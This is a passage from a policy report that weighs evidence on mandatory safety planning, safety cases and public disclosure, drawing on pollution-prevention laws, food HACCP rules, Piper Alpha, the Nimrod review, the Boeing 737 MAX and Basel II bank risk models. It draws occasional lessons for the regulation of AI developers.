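The economist Linda Bui studied state pollution-prevention programmes with data from the same federal register and found smaller effects. In *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011), she followed 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003 and estimated that a state programme lowered a plant's releases by about 12 per cent. A later version, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011), used nearly 6,500 plants and put the reduction at 11 to 15 per cent. The average plant in that sample released about 197,000 pounds a year, so the 60,000-pound reduction that Bennear estimated would be almost a third of its releases.

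The main reason for the gap is that neither of Bui's studies estimates the effect of a duty to plan. Her first study covers 38 state programmes, many of which offered help through telephone advice, visits from engineers, seminars and grants. Some charged plants a filing fee or fined them for failing to report. A state that only gave free advice counts as having a programme, just like one that required every plant to write a plan, and mixing the two could easily produce a lower average. Bui also kept only plants that reported in every year of the period, whose records make up about a third of those available.

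However, some planning states, including Massachusetts, also gave plants free technical advice. Bui found that advice and education worked better than the other measures she studied, so part of the reduction in Bennear's planning states may have come from visiting engineers' advice rather than from required planning.

Bui found that releases fell by about 24 per cent in states that started their programmes before the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. In states that started later, the estimated fall was about 5 per cent and not statistically distinguishable from zero. She and Kapon think plants in the later states had already learned what they needed from plants elsewhere. The information spread mainly within industries and much less between neighbouring states.

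If that is right, Bennear may have understated what planning achieved, because some of the unregulated plants in her comparison would have picked up ideas from the regulated ones. One firm's safety work could also improve another's without the two competing on safety, since a factory manager who hears that a cheaper solvent works will try it regardless of such competition.

Bui found that the federal programme's effect on plants in the early states faded slowly, and she asks whether the changes in behaviour were permanent. One explanation she offers is that plants cut releases to head off stricter rules, then relaxed their efforts when few appeared. Anthropic cited a similar change in the political climate when it withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally.

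### Targets and penalties that nobody could enforce

Some states in Bui and Kapon's study went beyond advice and set a statewide goal, such as cutting releases by 30 or 80 per cent from a base year. No plant faced a penalty if the state missed it. In these states, total releases per plant rose by 16.5 per cent after the programmes began and by more after the deadline. Bui and Kapon distrust that result because only 11 states had goals and many of the chemicals also came under the federal Clean Air Act. When they removed those chemicals, the increase disappeared, but the deadline still brought no significant reduction. A statutory goal doesn't seem to do much unless particular firms have to meet it.

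Penalties for failure to report led to lower releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Filing fees led plants to report higher releases, though Bui suspects that these plants were filling in their forms more carefully rather than polluting more. Comparing AI developers by the number of incidents they report presents the same problem, since the company that reports most honestly can appear to be the most dangerous.

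Other programmes that Coglianese and Nash discuss show the limits of planning. In 1998 the EPA and the metal-finishing industry agreed on a voluntary scheme that combined better management with ambitious environmental goals, and about 300 firms joined. Their pollution was well below its 1992 level, but much of the improvement had come before the scheme began. In Boston, the EPA set a public goal for cleaner water in the Charles River, and the water improved significantly. The researchers who studied that project gave much of the credit to the inspections and enforcement that followed from the goal.

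Private customers can also require planning. A survey of 3,200 factories compared those whose customers had made them adopt an environmental management system with those that had neither a system nor a customer insisting on one. Managers in the first group reported more progress on energy use, recycling, spills and leaks, but not significantly more in other areas. These results are self-reported, and managers who have just paid for a new system may be inclined to think well of it.

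Many of the experts at the workshop behind Coglianese and Nash's article believed that the largest environmental gains need heavy capital spending or a different business strategy, and doubted that requiring firms to plan would bring about either. The chlorine industry fits that view. It moved towards a cleaner production method between 1976 and 2001, but Stavins and Miller report that few existing plants converted. Regulation helped mainly by reducing customers' demand for chlorine, which led plants with older equipment to close, and a company is unlikely to decide to close its own plant because it was required to write a plan.

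### How a juice maker controls a hazard

Food safety has its own form of required planning, called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A processor lists what could make its food dangerous, finds the steps where it can stop each danger, and monitors those steps. The food industry developed the method for the American space programme, where testing the finished meals would have destroyed many of them. US regulators required it for seafood in 1995, for meat and poultry in 1996 and for juice in 2001.

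To write a food safety plan, the owner of a small apple-juice company first lists the hazards. Apples that have touched animal droppings may carry the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7, which can cause kidney failure. Mould on rotten apples produces a poison called patulin. A bottle may break on the filling line.

The owner next identifies the critical control points, the steps where the plant can prevent a hazard or reduce it to a safe level. Pasteurisation controls *E. coli*, but heating the juice does not reliably destroy patulin, so the plant has to control that poison earlier, when workers sort the fruit. Each point needs a limit that staff can check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests in its guidance heating apple juice to 71°C for six seconds, which the owner could adopt as the limit for the pasteuriser.

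The plan must then specify who or what checks that the process meets the limit, and what happens when it doesn't. A recorder might log the temperature continuously, while a valve sends underheated juice back to be heated again. Staff write down the failure and how they responded. Someone else checks the thermometer regularly and reviews the records, since an inaccurate thermometer can make a dangerous batch look safe.

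The juice rule goes further than a duty to plan. Processors must reduce the most resistant dangerous microbe in their juice at least 100,000-fold. If a litre of untreated juice contained 1,000 such bacteria, the treated juice could contain

1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01 per litre

or about one bacterium in every 100 litres. A processor may reach that figure by heat, ultraviolet light or another method, but it can't write a plan that aims lower. This performance standard supplies the adequacy standard that the Massachusetts Act and California's SB 53 both lack.

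The economists Minor and Parrett (2017) estimated that the juice rule prevented several hundred illnesses a year. This is encouraging for supporters of required planning because it measures illnesses rather than processors' own reports. But the same rule required both the plan and the 100,000-fold target, so the estimate can't show what planning would have done alone. Juice makers also had other reasons to improve. An outbreak from unpasteurised apple juice had killed a child in 1996, and in 1998 the FDA began to require warning labels on untreated juice.

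*Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes the latest expansion of HACCP as an example of regulation that can "cost a lot but deliver little". It argues that food makers already used the method where they needed it, and that most failures in processing plants now come from poor cleaning, sanitation or management. The piece is advocacy, but its last point identifies a real gap, because a dirty drain or a careless supervisor has no single critical point that a plant can monitor the way it logs a pasteuriser's temperature every second.

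### Meat plants and the *Salmonella* standard

Food makers have weak commercial reasons to be careful. Shoppers can't see bacteria, and people who fall ill often don't know which food caused it. When the US Department of Agriculture required HACCP plans in meat and poultry plants in 1996, it therefore added a test that did not depend on the plans. Government staff would take samples, and a plant would fail if too many contained *Salmonella*. The department based the limits on national surveys, which had found the bacterium on about 20 per cent of young chicken carcasses.

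A laboratory test costs less than an in-depth review of a plant's hazard analysis. It can show that a plan is failing even when the plan looks right on paper and the inspector does not know what is wrong with it.

In the first years of the programme, the share of chicken carcasses that tested positive for contamination fell to roughly half the earlier figure, and contamination also fell in ground beef. By 2005, however, the share for chicken had risen back to about 16 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide to national contamination, because the department chose plants for testing to enforce the rule rather than to measure the national average.

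A federal appeals court weakened the *Salmonella* standard for ground beef in 2001. Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company, had failed the test repeatedly, and the US Department of Agriculture had tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. The court ruled that the department could not do so because of the test alone. *Salmonella* might have arrived in the meat the company bought, so a failed test did not prove that the plant itself was unsanitary. Plants still had to have a HACCP plan after the ruling, but failing the test was less of a threat to them.

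After the ruling, contamination rose in chicken but kept falling in ground beef, the product in the case. Pressure from customers may be part of the reason. *The Impact of Market Mechanisms and HACCP Regulation on Food Safety Quality*, an empirical study of meat and poultry, found that market mechanisms and flexible rules such as HACCP did more for food safety than less flexible rules. A hamburger chain that buys beef in bulk can test it and drop a supplier, which a shopper with a single packet can't do.

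The study supports the idea that firms can have commercial reasons to be safe, at least where a large buyer can measure safety. It provides less evidence about whether a plan works without a target, because the same rule imposed both on American meat plants.

### A superior score before an outbreak

Large food buyers often rely on private auditors to check their suppliers. In July 2011 an auditor visited the packing house of Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, and gave it 96 points out of 100 and a rating of "superior". Within weeks, people who had eaten its melons began falling ill with *Listeria*. The outbreak killed 33 people, and investigators found the bacterium on the farm's packing equipment.

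The audit recorded that the farm was washing its melons in water without disinfectant, but the scoring scheme did not make this a reason to fail. The federal HACCP rules for juice and meat did not cover melons, so the case is weak evidence about those rules. It does show that the value of an outside check depends on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor can correctly find that a company followed its procedures even when those procedures leave out an essential step.

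### Which firms follow their own programmes

Companies now run compliance programmes in many fields besides food and pollution. Coglianese and Nash's *Compliance Management Systems* (2021) reviews the research on systems that assign responsibility for each legal duty, track progress and correct failures. Firms with certain types of system break the law less often and manage risk better, but the effects are "rather modest". Managers' attitudes, organisational culture and information technology, which a checklist doesn't supply, also matter.

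Even a modest effect may be partly due to the kind of firm that adopts a system. A company whose managers care about safety will probably write a better programme and also have fewer accidents, so some of the improvement attributed to the programme may come from the managers. One participant at the earlier Harvard workshop called the management system an "epiphenomenon" of whatever had made the firm want to improve. Mandatory programmes are a better test because careless firms have to adopt them too, which is another reason to give weight to Bennear's study.

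Companies could answer some of these questions by testing their own programmes. Garrett and Mitchell (2020), in *Testing Compliance*, looked at what America's 100 largest companies tell the public. Nearly all described an extensive compliance operation, but few disclosed any systematic testing of whether it worked. Garrett and Mitchell think it is rational for companies not to find out. A test may show that the company has wasted its money, embarrass the staff who designed the programme, and produce a record that a prosecutor can use. Regulators also have little reason to insist on testing, since a bad result would reflect badly on the programme they had demanded.

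One proposal is that the law should require companies to report on how they test their programmes and, in return, stop opponents from using those reports against them in court. This would remove one reason for companies not to look for problems. It would also make it harder to punish a company that found a serious problem and did not fix it.

Another obstacle is that firms may not want competitors to copy their programmes. The German engineering company Siemens pleaded guilty in a US bribery case in 2008, after paying more than $1.4 billion in bribes, and built a large new compliance programme overseen by two outside monitors. When journalists later asked to see the monitors' reports, Siemens objected that publication would give its competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective programme, and the Justice Department agreed. The judge accepted that much of the material was commercial. Siemens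 evidently thought that knowing how to prevent bribery gave it an advantage over other firms. That advantage may have encouraged it to invest in a good programme, but secrecy also prevents the kind of copying that Bui saw among factories.

Short and Toffel (2010) provide the best evidence on when companies follow through on a promise to police themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, they studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had used an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of these plants then complied better with the law.

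Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to do so when they had made those commitments under an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible because a willing manager can see from regular inspections that the effort matters and that rivals are not getting away with less, while a company that signs up to escape a penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed.

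Plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. The study of S&P 500 companies similarly found that mandatory planning had its largest effect at plants with experience of preventing pollution. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of a firm's existing willingness to comply but can't replace inspection and enforcement. This is a problem for legislatures, because the firms they worry about most are the least likely to follow their own plans.

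## Oil platforms, aircraft and bank risk models

A Massachusetts factory could keep operating regardless of what was in its toxics plan. In offshore oil, aviation and banking, a firm must show its safety work to a regulator and get approval first. This gives officials a chance to find a mistake before it hurts anyone. The EU's AI Office may not get that chance, because developers can release a model before officials have read the full model report. Officials who do review the work first still need enough information and skill to recognise a mistake.

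### The Piper Alpha fire

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, restarted a pump that had been out of service for maintenance, while work on a related safety valve was still unfinished. Condensate, a flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas, leaked out and exploded. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* recounts that pipelines from neighbouring platforms then ruptured and fed a fire hotter than 700°C. Within two hours, 167 people were dead. Sixty-one survived, some after jumping 175 feet into the sea.

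The Scottish judge William Cullen led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990. According to Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*, he found that the platform had no procedure for shift handovers and that staff often ignored the permit system, which should have stopped anyone using equipment under repair. He also criticised the government's inspectors. The law then consisted mainly of detailed prescriptive rules. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp say in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made* that these rules encouraged companies to think about compliance and gave them little reason to study the dangers of their own platforms.

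Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was to require the operator of every installation to submit a safety case to the regulator. He also wanted to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land. The government did both. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to run an offshore installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

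### As low as reasonably practicable

A safety case must show that the operator's management can keep the installation within the law, that the operator audits itself, and that it has identified and controlled the hazards that could cause a major accident. For a gas leak, the operator works out where gas could escape, how often that might happen, what could ignite the gas and who would be nearby. It then describes the detectors, shutdown valves, fire walls and shelter that would limit the harm, and says who maintains and tests them.

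The operator must also show that the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, this means taking every precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. An operator that could save one life every ten years, on average, by spending £200,000 would have to spend it. If the same improvement cost £500 million, it could probably refuse.

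HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) gives figures for a steel platform that began production in 1978. It held 155 people at a time, or about 310 counting those on leave. The company put each worker's yearly risk of death at 3.9 in 1,000, which it expected planned changes to reduce to 0.83 in 1,000. The expected number of deaths a year would therefore fall from

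310 × 0.0039 = 1.2

to

310 × 0.00083 = 0.26

The lower figure would not settle the matter, because the operator would still have to make any further change that was reasonably practicable.

This test is a loose adequacy standard. It lets HSE reject a programme for being too weak, which California's attorney general cannot do under SB 53. The test can also become stricter without a new law, for instance once one operator shows that a type of fireproofing is cheap and works. The European code's demand for state-of-the-art frameworks can tighten in the same way.

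### What HSE's assessors changed

The industry submitted 216 safety cases for existing installations by the November 1993 deadline. When HSE's assessors found a problem, they sent the company an "issue note". By the end of March 1995 they had sent 13 notes on problems that a company had to resolve before HSE would accept its case, and 575 on problems that might prevent acceptance.

In a sample of cases, about 10 per cent of the notes led to a tangible safety improvement, and the rest produced a clearer explanation or more information. If 10 per cent of all 588 notes led to improvements, the assessors' questions led directly to about 60, some of them substantial. The operator of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines after HSE pointed out the danger of a catastrophic mooring failure. The owner of a drilling rig could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable, so it withdrew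 the safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

HSE thought the indirect effect might be at least as large, because a company that expects experts to examine its safety case has a reason to fix faults before submitting it. That is plausible but hard to measure. Researchers from Aberdeen University asked 21 companies what had shaped their safety management. Nine said the regulations had influenced it directly, and most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. Three large oil companies had begun using safety cases worldwide, including where no law required them. They may have done this because it was easier to use one method everywhere, rather than to compete on safety.

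Assessment was slow, and HSE had accepted only 89 cases by the end of March 1995, eight months before the final deadline. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE accepted many cases on the basis of improvements that operators had promised but not yet made, including some work on the risk analysis itself.

### Deaths and leaks since Piper Alpha

Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) records four deaths offshore in the ten years to 2021, not counting helicopter flights. But disasters on that scale were rare before the regulations too, so their absence is weak evidence that the regulations work. Oil and gas leaks are a better measure because they are far more common and any of them might start a fire.

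Acheampong and colleagues found that the number of leaks fell by about 3.2 per cent a year from 1995 to 2011, after allowing for the type, age, location and water depth of installations. They took this as a sign that the safety-case system was working. But when they added the price of oil to the calculation, the trend was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Oil prices rose during much of the period, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of time. Every installation also needed a safety case, so there was no unregulated comparison group like the one in Bennear's study of American factories. The leak records start in 1992, so they don't cover the period before the reform.

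HSE's own early estimate, based on calculations from 13 safety cases, was more dramatic. It predicted that planned work would reduce expected deaths on those installations from 4 a year to 1.19, a fall of about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction, and their owners were rebuilding them partly for commercial reasons. The companies and their contractors had also done the calculations themselves.

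Other measures after the fire could explain some of the improvement. In 1989 the government required emergency valves on pipelines. Before Piper Alpha, operators had installed 10 systems for shutting off pipelines on the seabed. Afterwards they added 57 more, at a cost of over £250 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. The Aberdeen researchers estimated that by the end of 1995 the industry would have spent between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion in response to the disaster and Cullen's report, and that only about half of this would be due to the safety-case rule.

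More recent figures give a mixed picture:

| | 2012 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded leaks | 105 | 91 |
| Leaks classed as significant or major | 47 | 16 |
| Leaks for each million barrels of daily output | 67 | 67 |

Serious leaks seem to have become much rarer, while the total number of leaks fell only in line with production, though changes in the reporting rules make the comparison less reliable. Provisional figures in *Hydrocarbon Releases* (2026), by the industry's trade body OEUK, show 19 significant leaks and no major ones in 2025.

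In 2021, however, inspectors rated 26 per cent of the safety topics they examined as poor or worse. The training company Astutis puts the figure for 2024 at 30 per cent. All these installations needed an accepted safety case to operate, so acceptance doesn't guarantee that a company will maintain its equipment as it promised in the safety case.

International comparisons don't settle whether safety cases work. A co-chair of the American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill said that the death rate among offshore workers was five times as high in the Gulf of Mexico as in the North Sea, which has harsher weather (OE Digital's *Safety case may be in store for US*). The United States relied more on prescriptive rules, but the two industries also differed in other ways. By contrast, the engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that some industries with safety cases have much higher accident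 rates. Wilkinson replied in a review of her paper that North Sea data did not support her. The safety researcher Habli considers it an open question whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

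BAE Systems, the defence company responsible for supporting the aircraft, had drawn up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Yet Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", or unresolved, and nobody had properly assessed the hazard that led to the fire.

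He blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. If they had tried to find out how the aircraft might catch fire, they would have had to examine the changes made to it over the years, including equipment for refuelling in the air.

*The Nimrod Review* also describes pressure on the ministry's logistics organisation to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years. A 1998 report had already warned of low staffing and declining experience. Writing a safety case did not solve these problems, and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* argues that the document gave a false sense of security and took resources away from managing safety.

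This was paper compliance, even though an independent adviser took part. Unlike HSE, the ministry also operated the aircraft and was the customer for the work, so the organisation that judged the safety case also bore any delays and extra costs. The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and created a separate military airworthiness authority.

### Boeing employees working for the regulator

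In the United States, an aircraft maker can't sell a new design to airlines until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some manufacturers to do part of the checking. At Boeing, a unit of company employees acts on the FAA's behalf, reviewing designs and test results and deciding whether they meet the rules. These employees know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers.

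The manufacturer writes a certification plan for each part of a new design, explaining how it will prove compliance. The FAA chooses which plans to oversee itself and which to delegate. By 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for the Boeing 737 MAX (87 per cent). The delegated plans included those for the aircraft's new flight-control software, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

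Boeing added the software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s and handled differently in some conditions. If a sensor showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down without pilot action. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

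The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) examined how the FAA missed the danger. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would operate only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers did not give it special attention. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Some FAA test staff knew about these changes, but DOT OIG found that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not.

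DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that limitations in that process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. The FAA's guidance did not deal well with adding new technology to an old aircraft design. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* adds that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software.

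The high rate of delegation was therefore only part of the problem. Delegation can make sense if the regulator reviews the new and dangerous parts itself, but the FAA relied largely on Boeing's description to identify them. An official who believes a system is minor will see little reason to ask for its full analysis.

Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf also reported pressure. The inspector general's 2020 report, quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*, describes concerns about "undue pressure" on them at several Boeing sites. The FAA took formal action against Boeing over this in November 2018, after the first crash. The pressure did not necessarily cause the MCAS failure, but it weakens the case for delegation, which depends on these employees reporting problems even when their employer would rather they didn't.

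The FAA grounded the MAX after the second crash and took direct control of much of the work to make it safe. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had still improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The committee's investigation began with information from whistleblowers.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed several of the conditions:

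- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input.
- The FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features.
- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and gives them an FAA adviser they can contact.
- Managers at the manufacturer who interfere with those employees' work face civil penalties themselves, and whistleblowers at manufacturers gain legal protection.

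These changes target the failures in the MAX case fairly directly, but putting them into practice was harder. The inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA still lacked a strong system for directing its oversight to the greatest risks at Boeing. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the audit's recommendations but planned to complete 13 of them between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

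A bank's capital is money from shareholders and retained profits that can absorb losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Banking rules require more capital when a bank takes more risk. Shareholders usually expect a higher return than depositors, so banks have a reason to hold as little capital as they can.

Under Basel I, the international rules agreed in 1988, regulators sorted loans into a few broad categories and gave every ordinary business loan a "risk weight" of 100 per cent, whether the borrower was strong or close to failure. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year, and a formula turned that probability into a risk weight. A supervisor had to approve each model before the bank could use it to set its capital.

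The basic requirement is capital worth 8 per cent of a loan's risk-weighted value. Under the fixed weight, a bank that lends a company €100 million needs

€100 million × 100% × 8% = €8 million

If its model gives the company a 1 per cent chance of default, the Basel II formula produces a weight of about 92 per cent under standard assumptions, and the bank needs €7.4 million. If the model gives a 0.5 per cent chance, the weight is about 70 per cent:

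€100 million × 70% × 8% = €5.6 million

The borrower is the same in both cases, but the lower estimate frees €1.8 million of capital. With the original €7.4 million, the bank could now make about €132 million of such loans. For a risky borrower, lowering the estimate by half a percentage point, from 5 to 4.5 per cent, frees only about €0.4 million on a loan of the same size.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether German banks accurately estimated the chance that borrowers would default. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models, so the researchers could find companies that had borrowed from two banks, one whose estimate already determined its required capital and another whose model was still awaiting approval. Both banks were estimating the same company's default risk in the same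 year, but only the first could reduce its required capital by choosing a lower number.

Estimates were systematically lower where they affected how much capital banks had to hold. Actual default rates exceeded the models' predictions by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, so for loans with a predicted default rate of 1 per cent, 1.5 to 2 per cent of borrowers would default. The gap was larger for low-risk loans, where a small reduction in the estimate lowers the capital requirement most. Predictions of loan losses were also worse under the version of the rules that gave banks more freedom.

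The interest rates banks charged suggest they knew their models understated risk. They charged more on loans under the new system even though their models rated those loans as safer. A bank might also charge more because a borrower has few other places to go, but that would not explain why the errors were largest where they saved the most capital. The order in which banks moved their portfolios to the new system does not seem to explain the errors either, because banks started with the loans for which they had the most data, and those models should have been more accurate. The models continued to underpredict risk every year to 2012, through a downturn and a recovery, so bad luck in one crisis is an unlikely cause.

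Banks that adopted the new system increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that kept the fixed weights. The banks that could afford the systems supervisors required were mostly large, so the reform helped large banks expand at the expense of smaller rivals. Competition here rewarded the banks that reported less risk. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) say that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it.

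The Basel Committee, which sets the international rules, later limited how much capital banks can save by using their own models. Under a reform agreed in 2017, these banks must eventually count at least 72.5 per cent of the risk-weighted assets they would have under the standard method. This minimum limits the damage a bad model can do, though it doesn't correct the model.

### Whether the regulator could have found the error

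HSE's assessors had the best chance of finding a mistake before it caused harm. They assessed hazards that engineers understood, such as broken moorings and flooded pump rooms, and could refuse to let an installation operate until they were satisfied. They were less able to check the companies' estimates of how often accidents would happen. They also couldn't tell from a document what condition a platform would be in years later. Inspectors visiting offshore sites in 2021 recorded 752 failures to comply with the law, most often in maintenance.

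The Nimrod error should have been easier to find than most, because a reader could notice that 40 per cent of the hazards were unresolved, and ask why, without understanding the aircraft's fuel system. The ministry's team needed the independence and time to read the work critically and refuse to accept it.

The FAA engineers who needed to know about the stronger version of MCAS on the 737 MAX had not been told about it, so careful reading would not have been enough to find the error. The FAA needed to require Boeing to report important changes, and it needed its own test staff to pass on what they knew. It could also have tested how pilots responded when the sensor failed, without relying on Boeing's assumptions.

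For bank supervisors, the difficulty was spotting errors in banks' risk models. A large bank might have more than 100 models with thousands of settings, and an estimate of default risk that is half a percentage point too low looks reasonable on its own. Supervisors who wait for defaults find the error only after the bank has made the loans. But Behn and colleagues found some warning signs that appeared before the losses, in data from Germany's central bank, which helps to supervise the banks. When two banks gave different estimates for the same borrower, the one with the lower estimate often charged more interest. A supervisor could have looked for that pattern without building a better model of its own.

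Comparing firms in this way works only if they all answer the same question. German banks all had to estimate the chance of default within a year, but oil platforms differ in layout and aircraft in software. AI developers choose their own tests, so a regulator would have to require them all to run some of the same tests before it could compare their safety cases.

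## Publishing safety results: factories, water, restaurants, mines and cars

When firms must publish comparable safety results, customers, investors and neighbours can do some of the judging that otherwise falls to officials. But publishing makes a firm safer only if the results are truthful and people read them, understand them and act on them, perhaps by changing supplier or selling shares. Those actions must also help or hurt the firm enough for managers to change what they do, though managers may act earlier because they expect a reaction.

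| Published result | Who measures it | Who might react | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories' toxic releases | The factory | Neighbours, journalists, investors | Complain, publicise, sell shares |
| Drinking-water violations | Mostly the supplier | Customers | Complain, since few can switch |
| Restaurant hygiene grades | Government inspectors | Diners | Eat elsewhere |
| Mine-safety citations | Government inspectors | Investors | Sell shares |
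| Car crash-test ratings | Government and insurers' testers | Car buyers | Buy another car |

### Factories and the Toxics Release Inventory

According to Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register that Bennear used to study planning laws, as a last-minute addition to a 1986 law on chemical emergencies. Neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest, because publishing figures seemed weak compared with legal limits and strict penalties. Most of the releases that factories report are legal.

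Reported releases fell by 46 per cent between 1988 and 1999. They had already fallen by 37 per cent by 1993, and then fell by only about 2 per cent a year over the next five years. EPA officials thought the decline slowed because factories had made the cheap changes first and the economic boom then raised production. EPA (2025) puts the fall from 1998 to 2023 at 54 per cent, but reported releases rose by about 10 per cent between 2021 and 2023, as Borst (2025) noted in *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term*.

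Some of the decline had little to do with publication. The Clean Air Act of 1990 brought new controls on toxic air emissions. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40 per cent of the fall in releases to rivers and lakes after 1988. One closed, another cut production because demand was weak, and the third installed equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA. Electric utilities have made the largest cut in air releases more recently, according to EPA figures.

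Factories also measure their own releases, so some of the fall may exist only in their reports. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the air. They also checked the first digits of the numbers, because in many sets of real measurements about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9. The monitor readings roughly followed this pattern, but the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that plants were not estimating those two chemicals accurately. Neither test shows how much of the national fall came from changes in reporting. Plants that dropped below the reporting threshold, a problem Bennear measured in Massachusetts, also made the decline look larger than it was.

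There is better evidence that people noticed the figures. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost share value when the EPA released the data in June 1989. This may be because investors expected lawsuits or stricter laws, rather than because they cared about pollution itself. When companies are accused of breaking environmental rules, their share prices fall on average by no more than the legal penalties would explain, so investors seem to add little further punishment.

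Home buyers reacted too. When power plants and other industries joined the inventory in 1998, house prices in affected areas fell by 2 to 3 per cent, according to *Toxic Assets* (2012). A family whose house loses value has good reason to complain about the plant, but no direct way to make its owner compensate them.

The data was harder to understand than to notice, because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. A plant can cut its total pounds released a lot by using less of a heavy, fairly mild solvent. *Information Disclosure Policy* (Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, 2008) compared states that only passed on the raw figures with states that analysed them. Passing on raw figures lowered the pounds released but had little effect on health risks, while analysing them did reduce those risks. This suggests that plants improved whichever number readers could see.

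Plants also differed in how they responded. In *How firms respond to mandatory information disclosure*, Doshi, Dowell and Toffel (2013) studied plants' responses after a rule change added chemicals to the list. Plants improved faster if they were near their headquarters or the company's other plants, especially plants in the same industry. Large plants improved more slowly than small ones in areas with few other businesses, but not in crowded areas. In The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory*, Toffel and Dowell suggest that nearby sister plants supply expertise and give a company more to lose if its local reputation suffers, while a dominant employer can resist pressure from its neighbours.

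Plants owned by private companies also did better than those owned by listed companies. This is some evidence against the idea that falling share prices drove the improvement. Toffel and Dowell's explanation is that listed companies concentrate on short-term returns, while private owners are more willing to invest for the long term.

The inventory probably did push some plants to pollute less, but the 46 per cent figure can't serve as an estimate of how much.

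### Water suppliers that had to report to their customers

Since 1999, American community water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any standards they violated. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every household. Smaller suppliers could publish it in a newspaper, and the smallest could provide it on request.

*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) tracked 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Suppliers that had to post their reports to customers cut total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. For large suppliers, this meant going from about one violation every two years to about one every three.

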